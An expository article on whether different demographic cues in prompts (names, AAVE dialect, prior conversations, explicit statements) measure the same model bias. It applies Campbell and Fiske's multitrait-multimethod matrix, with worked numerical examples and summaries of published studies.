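# Testing whether demographic cues in prompts measure the same thing: convergent and discriminant validity in language model evaluation

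## Demographic cues in prompts and what they are taken to measure

A demographic cue is anything in a prompt meant to tell a language model, openly or indirectly, which group the user belongs to. The model receives only text, so if it treats users differently by race or gender, it does so because of something they wrote or something the software stored about them. To measure this difference in treatment, researchers add a cue to a set of prompts and look at how the answers change.

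In *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled a user's race in four ways when asking a model the same yes-or-no question, whether the user should go to the doctor after two days of unexplained weight loss. In the first, a memory note before the question gives the user's name as Tyrone. The second has no note and instead changes the wording to "I done had unexplained weight loss", which is African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect that many but not all Black Americans speak. In the third, the question follows an earlier conversation between a Black man and a chatbot about converting a 2011 Cadillac Escalade to electric power. In the fourth, the memory note reads "User is a Black male".

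Each of these belongs to one of four cue types, or families of cues that work the same way: names, dialect, dialogue history and explicit statements. An explicit statement names the group. The other three types are implicit cues, so the model has to infer the group and may fail to. The dialect version signals only race, while the rest signal a Black man. It also rewrites the question, whereas the others leave the question unchanged and add text before it, in one case a whole exchange about cars. Most studies have used a single cue type and reported the result as a finding about race or gender, which makes sense only if all four types test the same thing, or nearly so.

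### From job applications to prompts

The method comes from the social sciences. An audit study puts comparable people from two groups into the same real situation and records how each fares. In the labour-market version, researchers sent pairs of trained actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, to interview for the same jobs. They matched each pair on traits such as height, dress and dialect. But no two people match completely, the actors knew what the study was for, and the cost kept the number of pairs small. Written applications from fictitious people avoid these problems, and researchers in Britain were already using them around 1970.

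Most later work looks back to *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, a 2004 experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan. They sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning each résumé a White-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh, or a Black-sounding one, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a ratio of 1.5. Because the names were assigned at random, nothing else on the résumés could account for the gap.

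What exactly the employers were responding to is a subtler matter, and Bertrand and Mullainathan were careful about it. They picked first names that Massachusetts birth certificates showed to be far more common in one group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they took the person to be. Maurice and Jerome failed this check: distinctively Black in the records, but many people did not hear them that way. In a footnote they conceded that their results are strictly about "the racial soundingness of names". Some employers may never have noticed the name, and the average Black applicant may not have such a distinctive one. They had also thought about signalling race through affiliation with a minority group, and decided that this would convey too much besides race. (A name can convey other things as well, social class among them.)

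To apply this design to language models, researchers mostly just replace the employer with the model and the callback with the model's answer. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan, 2025) points out that many tests of bias in language models directly apply methods for studying people. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so the hiring study had to send several different résumés to each advertisement. With a model, researchers can use the identical prompt for every name on a list, starting a new conversation each time. They can also leave the name out, which a résumé doesn't allow. Studies of models can therefore include a no-cue baseline, meaning the model's answers to the same prompts with no demographic cue added.

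*This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 90 bias tests from 77 papers. For 71% of the tests, researchers gave no reason for the terms they used to represent each group, and for 20% they did not even list the terms. Only 18% of the tests used anything beyond pronouns, names and identity terms such as "a woman" or "Muslims", so tests based on dialect were rare. The review describes the field in early 2023, when 68% of the tests looked only at base models and not at any application built on them.

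### Personalization and bias

Researchers use demographic cues to study personalization and bias. Personalization is how a model adapts to one group, so researchers compare its answers with and without a cue for that group. For example, they might compare its answers to a Black user with its answers to a user it has no information about. Bias is a difference in how the model responds to different groups where there should be none, so researchers compare its answers to cues for two groups.

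A model can show a personalization effect but no measured bias. Suppose it recommends a doctor on 60% of prompts with no cue, and on 70% when the user has a typically Black name. That is a personalization effect of ten percentage points. If the figure is also 70% when the name is typically White, the bias on this measure is zero, and the answers may have changed simply because the prompt included a name.

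Deciding when a model's responses should not differ between groups requires a judgement that no statistic can supply. Tonneau and colleagues used medical prompts whose symptoms a physician had reviewed, limited to cases where the right advice does not depend on the patient's demographics. A gap between Black and White users on those prompts is hard to defend. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that 22% of tests left it unclear how a good model would behave, and that many others assumed a good model treats every group alike. They think this assumption needs an argument. Equally negative text about two groups does more harm to the one that readers already stereotype, because people tend to remember what confirms their beliefs.

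### Constructs and operationalisations

Personalization and bias are constructs, which researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from measurements. A single answer is not enough to establish either. The idea of a construct comes from psychological testing, and its classic treatment is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Their constructs were attributes, such as proneness to anxiety, that testers assume people have and expect test scores to reflect.

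One of their examples shows when construct validity matters. Scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweaty palms. Someone who says that the test measures anxiety needs more evidence, because the same correlation could appear if the test measured academic ambition. The tester could threaten the students' finances instead of their grades, since the same result would no longer be expected if the test measured ambition. The tester could also check whether scores correlate with vocational aims, as they should if the test measures ambition. Construct validity is the degree to which the accumulated evidence of this kind lets a measurement support conclusions about the construct.

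The operationalisation of a construct is the concrete procedure that stands in for it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many of the harms discussed in the algorithmic fairness literature arise from a mismatch between the two, which computer scientists overlook because they talk as though the two were the same. In their most telling example, American hospitals use predictive models to select the patients with the greatest care needs for programmes that offer extra help, and many of these models operationalise needs as costs. But a patient's costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had incurred much lower costs than White patients with comparable needs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black, although the country's racial health disparities would, if anything, lead one to expect Black patients to be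 overrepresented. Checking the model's forecasts would not reveal this problem, because a model can forecast costs very accurately even when costs are a poor measure of needs.

For demographic cues, the construct is what Tonneau and colleagues call demographically conditioned model behavior, which is systematic variation in a model's outputs across social groups. It is an attribute of the model, not the user's race, and usually there is no user. The cue, the prompts and the answer format together make up the operationalisation, so replacing "Tyrone" with a sentence of AAVE changes the operationalisation but supposedly not the construct.

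### The interchangeability assumption

The assumption under test is that cues for one group are interchangeable, so that a study which used names would have reached the same conclusion with dialect, an earlier conversation, or a plain statement of race. A researcher can avoid this assumption by making a narrower claim. Tests with 50 names can show that a model suggests lower salaries to users with those names, but the claim that it suggests lower salaries to Black users needs support from other cues.

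Cronbach and Meehl held that one test can stand in for another only if the two correlate so highly that neither has much reliable variation of its own. Otherwise, a researcher has to keep the measures separate or carry out full construct validation. They did allow that two very different procedures can measure the same thing without a direct comparison. Physicists, for example, measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a room in different ways, but a well-supported theory ties both procedures to one quantity. No comparable theory connects a model's response to the name "Tyrone" with its response to the phrase "done had", so for now the case for treating such cues as interchangeable has to rest on data.

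In some earlier data, naming a race and signalling it through dialect produced opposite results. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and in standard American English, and measured which adjectives each model associated with the writer. These prompts never mentioned race, and in one version of the experiment each AAVE text was paired with a standard English translation to keep the meaning fixed. The researchers also asked the models about African Americans directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant", whereas their leading adjectives when dialect was the only cue were all negative, such as "lazy". On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, GPT-3.5 averaged about 1.0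 with race stated and about −1.0 with dialect.

The dialect effect also appeared in decisions. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted writers of AAVE 68.7% of the time and writers of standard English 62.1%. When the crime was first-degree murder and the choice was between a life sentence and death, the models sentenced writers of AAVE to death 27.7% of the time and writers of standard English 22.8%. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and deliberately noisy text, and concluded that a general prejudice against non-standard writing could not explain the stereotypes.

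Two cues for the same group therefore gave results with opposite signs, a severe disagreement between supposed measures of one thing. The models are now outdated, though; the newest was a 2023 version of GPT-4. They were also judging a third person, and a model that does this badly might still give even-handed advice to a user with a symptom. Finally, the comparison was between an implicit cue and an explicit one. Developers train models to be careful when a prompt names a race, so one could accept all these results and still expect implicit cues to agree with each other.

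In 2023, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues noted that researchers rarely compared a proposed measure with existing ones, and gave this as an example of a threat to validity in the tests they reviewed. Practice has changed since then. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, for example, Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires designed for humans on sexism, racism and morality, and examined whether the scores correlate with one another as theory predicts.

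Comparing results from separate studies is a poor substitute for an experiment designed to compare cues. Morehouse and colleagues describe two studies of gender and occupation that seem to contradict each other. In one, models consistently matched men's names with jobs like surgeon and women's names with jobs like nurse. In the other, a model gave résumés of similar quality the same score whether the candidate was a man or a woman. The disagreement could come entirely from the difference between pairing words and rating résumés. To learn anything about cues, a researcher has to change only the cue and keep the model, the rest of the prompt and the answer format fixed.

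Campbell and Fiske published criteria for interpreting such a comparison in 1959, and Tonneau and colleagues applied them to race and gender cues in 2026. Cronbach and Meehl had already noted that when two measures that should agree do not, researchers cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the problem is in the first measure, the second, or the way they defined the construct.

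## How Campbell and Fiske's matrix separates a trait from the method used to measure it

Two sets of scores can correlate because they reflect the same trait or because the same method produced both. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to tell which. One of their examples comes from a study of 57 people, whose attitudes towards their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64 in interviews. This was weak evidence for a general attitude towards authority, because attitudes towards peers, who have no authority, correlated with both just as strongly in the interviews. When the attitude towards the father came from the interview and the attitude towards the boss from a checklist, the correlation was only 0.19. The interview and checklist measures of attitude towards the boss correlated at −0.10, although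 they were meant to measure the same thing.

Much of the 0.64 therefore probably came from the interviews. Campbell and Fiske called this method variance, meaning variation in scores that comes from the way of measuring and not from the thing measured. One form is the halo effect, where a rater's general impression of someone affects every rating. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike found that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63, which he thought too high to be believable. To demonstrate method variance, a researcher has to measure at least two traits with at least two methods, applying every method to every trait. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of all the resulting correlations.

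### A small matrix with invented numbers

Suppose a psychologist worries that an anxiety questionnaire really measures ambition, as Cronbach and Meehl worried about theirs. The psychologist gives 200 students a questionnaire with separate scales for anxiety and ambition, and asks their teachers to rate them on both traits.

| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Ambition, questionnaire | Anxiety, teachers | Ambition, teachers |
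|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Ambition, questionnaire | 0.30 | (0.80) | | |
| Anxiety, teachers | **0.55** | 0.15 | (0.75) | |
| Ambition, teachers | 0.12 | **0.50** | 0.28 | (0.70) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, or how well each measure agrees with itself (monotrait-monomethod). The numbers in bold, which Campbell and Fiske call validity values, are correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods (monotrait-heteromethod). The 0.30 and 0.28 are correlations between different traits measured by the same method (heterotrait-monomethod). The 0.15 and 0.12 are correlations between different traits measured by different methods (heterotrait-heteromethod).

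Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for such a matrix:

1. Correlations for the same trait across methods should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to be worth pursuing. Here they are 0.55 and 0.50. With 200 students anything above about 0.14 is significant, so only the demand for a worthwhile size has any bite.
2. Each of these should exceed the correlations in its row and column between measures that share neither trait nor method. Both easily exceed 0.15 and 0.12. Campbell and Fiske remarked that this may seem too obvious to need stating, but that published measures often fail it.
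3. Each should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Both exceed 0.30 and 0.28.
4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations with one another whichever methods the researcher uses. Two traits yield only one such correlation per pair of methods, so the example has no pattern to compare.

The first criterion concerns convergent validity, or whether different methods of measuring the same trait agree. The others concern discriminant validity, or whether measures of different traits can be told apart even when they share a method.

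To apply the last criterion, the psychologist would need a third trait. Campbell and Fiske's invented matrix has three traits and three methods. The general level of the correlations differs between methods, but traits A and B correlate more highly than any other pair under each one (0.51, 0.68 and 0.67). In a real data set with 22 traits, Campbell and Fiske compared the 231 correlations between traits in people's self-ratings with the same 231 in teammates' ratings. The two lists correlated at 0.84.

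Now suppose some students agree with almost any statement about themselves, and some teachers give high ratings for everything. The reliabilities can stay the same because these habits are stable.

| | Anxiety, questionnaire | Ambition, questionnaire | Anxiety, teachers | Ambition, teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Ambition, questionnaire | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
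| Anxiety, teachers | **0.30** | 0.25 | (0.75) | |
| Ambition, teachers | 0.29 | **0.26** | 0.62 | (0.70) |

The correlations in bold are still significantly above zero, so a psychologist who computed only these could report modest success. But students' self-reported ambition predicts the teachers' ratings of ambition (0.26) about as well as it predicts their ratings of anxiety (0.25), and self-reported anxiety predicts the teachers' ratings of ambition slightly better (0.29). Anxiety barely passes the comparison with measures that share neither trait nor method, and ambition fails it. Both correlations in bold are far below the correlations of 0.70 and 0.62 between different traits measured the same way.

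Campbell and Fiske gauge method variance by comparing how strongly two traits correlate when the same method measures both and when a different method measures each. With the same method, the correlations average 0.29 in the first table and 0.66 in the second. With different methods, they average about 0.14 and 0.27. The comparison is fair only if the measures have similar reliabilities.

Real matrices can be harder to interpret. In 1956 the psychologist Mayo compared peers' ratings of 166 people's intelligence and effort with objective measures of both. Rated intelligence correlated with measured intelligence at 0.46, and rated effort with measured effort at 0.40, which were impressive figures by the standards of the field. However, rated intelligence correlated just as strongly with measured *effort*, and the two ratings correlated with each other at 0.66, though the two objective measures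 correlated at only 0.10. The ratings probably reflected something real, but they did not separate intelligence from effort.

### Reliability and the correction for attenuation

The main diagonal of an ordinary correlation matrix contains only ones, because any variable correlates perfectly with itself. In Campbell and Fiske's matrix, the main diagonal contains reliability estimates instead, as Lancaster University's glossary entry *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* notes. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that is not random noise. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies classical test theory to language technology. In this theory, an observed score X is the sum of a true score T and a random error E that is unrelated to T. Reliability is then the variance of T divided by the variance of X.

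Researchers cannot observe T, but they can estimate reliability by taking the measurement twice. If the true scores have not changed and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated and equally large, the two sets of scores share only T, so their correlation equals the reliability. Reliabilities therefore belong in the same table as the other correlations. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible.

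Reliabilities also limit the other numbers in the table. Two noisy measures of exactly the same thing will not correlate perfectly, and the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked this out in the early twentieth century. His correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by that ceiling to estimate what it would be without random noise:

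corrected correlation = r_xy / sqrt(r_xx · r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation, and r_xx and r_yy are the two reliabilities. In the first invented table, the questionnaire and the teachers' ratings of anxiety correlate at 0.55 and have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.75. The ceiling is sqrt(0.85 × 0.75), or about 0.80, and the corrected correlation is 0.55 / 0.80, or about 0.69.

Noise can make a sound measure fail. If the ratings came from one hurried teacher and had a reliability of 0.20, the ceiling on the correlation would drop to 0.41, and the same underlying agreement of 0.69 would appear as a correlation of 0.28. That is below the 0.30 correlation between anxiety and ambition on the questionnaire, so anxiety would fail the comparison with different traits measured by the same method. The psychologist might then wrongly blame method variance.

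Low reliability explains some weak correlations between methods, but not all of them. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, investigators measured traits such as honesty and "school drive" through classmates' judgements and a word-association test. Of the four traits in Campbell and Fiske's table, school drive had the highest correlation between the two methods, at only 0.16. Its word-association score had a reliability of 0.36, against 0.89 for the classmates' judgements. Correcting for this raises the correlation to about 0.28, still far below the 0.78 between school drive and honesty when classmates judged both.

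The correction also does not remove method variance, because a stable habit of agreeing with everything is not random noise. In the second invented table, the correction raises the correlation between anxiety and ambition on the questionnaire from 0.70 to 0.85. If the students' habit of agreeing produced most of that correlation, the corrected figure is further from the true relationship between the traits than the uncorrected one.

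### Rules of thumb and formal tests

Campbell and Fiske gave no rule for how much larger one correlation has to be than another, or for how many exceptions to tolerate. This matters in a big matrix. In one of their data sets, 124 trainee clinical psychologists rated themselves on 22 traits and were also rated by staff and teammates. Each same-trait correlation there is compared with 42 correlations between different traits and different raters, so sampling error alone will make a few of those larger. Campbell and Fiske used a rough test of whether each same-trait correlation exceeded more of the 42 than expected by chance, and 13 of the 22 traits passed for all three pairs of raters. They admitted that the test relied on a dubious assumption of independence.

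They also thought summary statistics were inappropriate at that stage. They wanted a researcher to look at the whole matrix and decide which methods to replace and which concepts to sharpen, rather than judge a finished test. This is a reasonable defence for someone developing a measure, but less so for a researcher who wants to report that a measure passed or failed.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, keep the original comparisons and add significance tests. They ask for several indicators of each combination of trait and method, such as several questions on the same scale, and use them to estimate correlations free of measurement error. They then compare averages of these correlations and attach a standard error to each difference. (They count five criteria, because they separate the pattern of correlations among traits from their average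 level.)

Their demonstration uses data from 18,047 eighth-grade students on five traits, including self-concept and achievement, in each of five school subjects. The school subjects take the place of methods. Correlations between the same trait in two subjects averaged 0.43, which is 0.28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects but only 0.04 higher than the average for different traits within one subject. With so many students, even 0.04 is statistically significant, but statistical significance does not show whether the margin is large enough to call the traits distinct.

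The demonstration also shows, as Campbell and Fiske had noticed, that what counts as a trait depends on the question. Students' self-concept in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with their self-concept in physics, and at 0.35 with their extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The difference of 0.16 is evidence for validity if a researcher is studying self-concept, but evidence against it if the researcher is studying attitudes to mathematics. Either choice is legitimate, but researchers have to say in advance which dimension is the trait.

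### Why factor models often fail

Another response to the lack of a test was to model the matrix directly. In the most popular model, each score is the sum of a part due to the trait, a part due to the method and a remainder. If a program could estimate the size of each part, researchers would not need to compare correlations by eye to separate trait from method.

A simplified version applied to the second invented table shows the difficulty. Suppose all four measures have the same share of trait variance, t, and the same share of method variance, m. Let p be the correlation between the two traits and q the correlation between the two methods' effects. The model then implies:

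- same trait, different methods: t + mq = 0.28
- different traits, same method: tp + m = 0.66
- different traits, different methods: tp + mq = 0.27

The numbers on the right are averages from the table. There are three equations and four unknowns, so many solutions fit perfectly, and no analysis of this table alone can determine which is correct. In one solution, the methods are unrelated (q = 0), each score is 28% trait and 39% method, and anxiety and ambition are nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.96. In another, anxiety and ambition are unrelated (p = 0), each score is 1% trait and 66% method, and the methods' effects correlate at 0.41.

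Campbell and Fiske found the same ambiguity in tests of mechanical and electrical knowledge, each measured with verbal and pictorial questions. By one estimate, 61% of the systematic variance was common to all four measures. This shared variance could have reflected general workshop experience or just skill at multiple-choice tests. They considered it uninterpretable until someone added traits and methods that differed more.

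Larger matrices supply more equations, but in practice this often doesn't help. In *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Brannick and Spector (1990) fitted the full model to 18 published matrices with at least three traits and three methods. Twelve did not converge, which means the program never settled on a solution. Seventeen gave impossible values, such as correlations above 1 or negative error variances. Only one had neither problem. Small samples do not explain this, because only two of the eight matrices with more than 200 people converged, and one of those two gave impossible values.

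Brannick and Spector then generated matrices from known parameters, with no sampling error, and gave them to the program. It often failed to recover those parameters, especially when there were only two methods. In one run it returned the wrong answer without any warning. Statisticians have since developed simpler models that converge more often because they restrict the form method effects can take, but Marsh and colleagues note that experts still disagree about which to use. Marsh and colleagues' own approach avoids the problem by estimating one factor for each combination of trait and method, without splitting that factor into a trait part and a method part.

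### Agreement without validity

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) hold in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this view, a correlation with another test is irrelevant to validity, so better statistics would not answer their objection. They want researchers to study the process by which the attribute affects the score.

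A matrix that appears to support a measure's validity could still mislead. If the anxiety questionnaire and the teachers both respond to how much students talk about their worries, an anxious student who keeps quiet will score low on both, and the first invented table could look exactly as it does. Adding a measure of talkativeness might expose the mistake, but only if the psychologist thinks to include one. Campbell and Fiske acknowledged that a researcher can show that a measure has little overlap with particular measures of other traits, but never that it differs from all other traits.

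The objection weakens negative results much less. If one attribute mostly determines the scores on two reliable measures, and the people tested differ enough in that attribute, the scores have to correlate. If they don't, something is wrong with the claim that the two measures capture the same thing. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither method measures the trait adequately, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. High correlations elsewhere in the matrix can suggest what a method is measuring instead of the trait. The matrix is therefore more useful for refuting a claim of validity than for establishing one.

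In *The Method in Multitrait-Multimethod (MT-MM)*, Fiske (1997) accepted something close to the causal view. Like Cronbach and Meehl, he contrasted psychology with the measurement of temperature. Psychologists have no theory of method to match the physicists', so Fiske recommended the matrix as a "prop" until they do. He doubted that published matrices had improved much on the "dismaying set" in the 1959 paper. As a remedy, he suggested that researchers label every measurement with its method as well as its trait, as they already do when they distinguish self-ratings from peer ratings.

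### Uses in language technology

By 2023, researchers had applied the matrix to the evaluation of generated text. Xiao and colleagues examined 16 metrics for summaries, treating qualities such as coherence, fluency and relevance as traits and different raters as methods. If one rater's scores for coherence and relevance correlate more highly with each other than two raters' scores for coherence do, the scores may reflect the rater's general tendencies. Xiao and colleagues found that human evaluations conflated qualities that were supposed to be distinct. Researchers usually check automatic metrics against human judgement, so this is a problem for the metrics too.

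The convergence criterion can be easy to meet on its own. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) had language models play users with assigned personalities and measured six facets of personality by several methods. Correlations between different measures of the same facet averaged 0.73 and were significantly above zero in 99% of 360 tests. They exceeded the correlations between different facets measured the same way in only 71% of tests, and 68% satisfied the first three criteria together. Results were worst for creative imagination and intellectual curiosity. These two facets are closely related, so the methods may not be the only reason.

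The results can also depend on which scores are correlated. *EviDial* (2026) applies the matrix to automated assessment of depression, with nine symptoms as traits and five protocols as methods. Correlations averaged 0.738 for the same symptom across protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms within a protocol. After the researchers subtracted each participant's average, these fell to 0.620 and −0.069. Part of that fall is arithmetic, because scores that must average zero for each person cannot all rise together. *EviDial* warns that these correlations do not independently confirm construct validity.

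When the subjects are models instead of people, the small number of subjects is a limitation. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares scores on a new questionnaire for language models with scores on a standard personality inventory. With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significantly different from zero. Both instruments are questionnaires, so agreement between them is closer to the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum than agreement between a questionnaire and observed behaviour would be.

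Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. The benchmarks had not been designed to cover every concept in every format, so the researchers could not build a full matrix. Instead, they tested whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks for different concepts. Rankings on safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, agreement was often as strong between concepts as within them, and in some cases benchmarks with the same format agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model, tracked performance on reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other measures of bias.

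*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious proposal, but it is conceptual and has no matrix of data behind it. The paper represents each of a model's answers as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together, and rewrites nine existing metrics as distances and spans in that space. The methods are ways of changing the prompt, such as paraphrasing, translation or assigning the model a role. Sakhawat and colleagues treat the observed movement of an answer as the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error. If a model's answers shift a lot under translation but hardly at all under paraphrase, they attribute the shift to the change of language and not to general instability. They restrict the framework to tasks where meaning changes gradually, which excludes arithmetic and code.

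The three traits in this scheme are instability, position and breadth of coverage. The scheme uses five ways of changing the prompt to measure instability, but none of them to measure position or coverage. It therefore has no cells for different traits measured by the same method, and Campbell and Fiske relied on those cells to detect method variance. To fill them, researchers would have to measure every trait using the same prompt changes.

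## How the method was applied to race and gender cues, and the correlations it gave

Tonneau and colleagues filled those cells for race and gender by asking language models the same questions with cues for different groups, using several cue types for each group. Their data therefore include one group signalled in different ways as well as different groups signalled in the same way. Dialect is the exception because they used it only for Black users.

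### The questions

Most of the raw material came from an earlier project. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, wrote short first-person questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking. They placed real conversations between people and chatbots in front of each question and checked whether a model's advice varied with the demographics of the person in the conversation. A typical medical question gives a symptom and how long it has lasted, and asks whether to go to the doctor. The legal questions name a city and ask about a right, such as whether a landlord can raise the rent without notice. The salary questions describe a job offer and the user's qualifications, and ask what starting pay to request. (Kearney and colleagues also covered government benefits and politically charged facts, which Tonneau and colleagues left out.)

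For each symptom, Kearney and colleagues kept the duration and wording that the model under test was least certain about, and they picked the city for each legal question the same way. This selection is sensible for detecting an influence, because a model that always answers "Yes" to a question will do so whatever conversation comes before it. It probably also makes the effects larger than they would be on ordinary questions.

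Tonneau and colleagues took 501 of these questions and recombined their parts, which probably weakened the selection. For healthcare, they crossed 185 symptom descriptions with 24 ways of asking whether to seek care, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, to get 4,440 prompts. They combined 100 job profiles with 66 cities for salaries, and 197 scenarios with 63 cities for legal advice, then drew 5,000 prompts from each set of combinations. Every prompt restricts the answer to "Yes" or "No", or to a single dollar amount.

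### The cues

For the name cue, Tonneau and colleagues used three published lists of first names, by Tzioumis, by Elder and Hayes, and by Rosenman and colleagues. They considered Black men, Black women, White men and White women, and kept the 50 names from each list most strongly associated with each group. The lists differ considerably. For Black men, the Elder and Hayes list includes Jamal and Darryl, the Rosenman list includes Jamarius and Tyquan, and the Tzioumis list includes Roosevelt and Ulysses. The Rosenman list shares no Black names with the other two, but the Tzioumis list shares 17 of every 50 with the Elder and Hayes list.

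For dialogue history, Tonneau and colleagues used conversations from PRISM, which Kearney and colleagues had also used, and the Community Alignment Dataset (CAD). In both datasets, people talked to chatbots and reported their own demographics. Tonneau and colleagues kept only people based in the United States, which matters for PRISM because, as Kearney and colleagues point out, most of its Black participants are from Africa. They then formed 50 sets of four conversations from each dataset, with one conversation from each combination of race and gender. In CAD, the four people in a set started from the same opening message, so the topic is roughly constant. In PRISM, the conversations in a set match in structure, such as the number of turns, but can be about anything. One PRISM user asks why cats are so cool, and another opens with the view that African Americans should receive reparations.

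The 23 explicit statements are built from words for race, gender and nationality. Eleven describe a Black user ("a Black male", "African American"), eight describe a White user, and four give a gender but no race.

Tonneau and colleagues produced the dialect cue by having GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, translate each prompt into AAVE as literally as possible. A native speaker then reviewed the translations. For example, "I have been bruising easily for 12 hours" became "I been bruizin' easy for 12 hours". This cue has no White counterpart, because the original prompts are already in standard American English and serve as the no-cue baseline.

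| Condition | Versions of each question | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 200 from each of three lists | 8,664,000 |
| Dialogue history | 200 from each of two datasets | 5,776,000 |
| Explicit statements | 23 | 332,120 |
| Dialect | 1 | 14,440 |
| No cue | 1 | 14,440 |

The total is 14.8 million prompts, but more than 97% of them are names or dialogue histories.

Three models answered the prompts: LLaMA-3.1 8B, a widely used open-weight model from Meta; OLMo2-7B, a fully open-source model of similar size; and GPT-5.2, then a frontier model from OpenAI. The two open models answered in three runs with different random seeds, and GPT-5.2 in one. Tonneau and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to limit costs. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the two open models were small even then, so the correlations are better evidence about the measurement method than about how current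 models treat people.

### Fitting cues and groups into the matrix

Here, prompts replace the students in the invented anxiety questionnaire example, groups replace the traits, and cue types replace the methods. A prompt's score is how far the model's answer shifts when a cue is present. Each healthcare prompt therefore has one score for Black users signalled by name, another for White users signalled by name, another for Black users signalled by an earlier conversation, and so on.

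The correlation between a model's answers to Black users signalled by name and its answers to Black users signalled by conversation measures convergent validity. The correlation between its answers to Black and White users, both signalled by name, is the kind Campbell and Fiske used to detect method variance. The analogy with traits such as anxiety and ambition is a little strained, because those traits are different by definition, whereas a model may have no reason to respond differently to two groups. But it gives the right comparison for testing whether a set of answers reflects the group or the cue.

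The list of scores for one cue is its deviation vector: for each prompt, the average answer with the cue minus the average answer without it. Suppose a model answers "Yes, go to the doctor" at these invented rates. (They assume many answers to each version of a prompt, which Tonneau and colleagues did not have for every cue.)

| Prompt | No cue | Black names | White names | AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
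| Headache for two days | 40% | 50% | 49% | 40% |
| Fever for a few weeks | 90% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Sore throat for 24 hours | 20% | 26% | 27% | 14% |
| Unexplained weight loss for two days | 70% | 68% | 68% | 58% |

Subtracting the no-cue column gives three deviation vectors, in percentage points:

- Black names: (+10, +2, +6, −2)
- White names: (+9, +2, +7, −2)
- AAVE: (0, +2, −6, −12)

Tonneau and colleagues compared such vectors with Pearson's correlation, which for two vectors x and y is

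r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / sqrt( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the two vectors. The average for Black names is +4, and subtracting it leaves (+6, −2, +2, −6). The average for AAVE is −4, which leaves (+4, +6, −2, −8). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry gives 24, −12, −4 and 48, with a sum of 56. The squares sum to 80 for the names and 120 for AAVE, so r = 56 / sqrt(80 × 120), or about 0.57. The same calculation for Black names and White names gives 76 / sqrt(80 × 74), or about 0.99.

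If the baseline were not subtracted, the correlations would be almost useless for comparing the cues' effects. The raw percentages for Black names and AAVE correlate above 0.99, because a fever that has lasted for weeks gets more "Yes" answers than a day-old sore throat whichever cue is used.

Pearson's correlation measures only whether the same prompts move far up or down relative to each cue's average effect. It ignores some things a user would care about, such as the direction of that average effect. In this example, Black names make the model four points more likely on average to recommend a doctor and AAVE makes it four points less likely, yet the correlation between their effects is positive.

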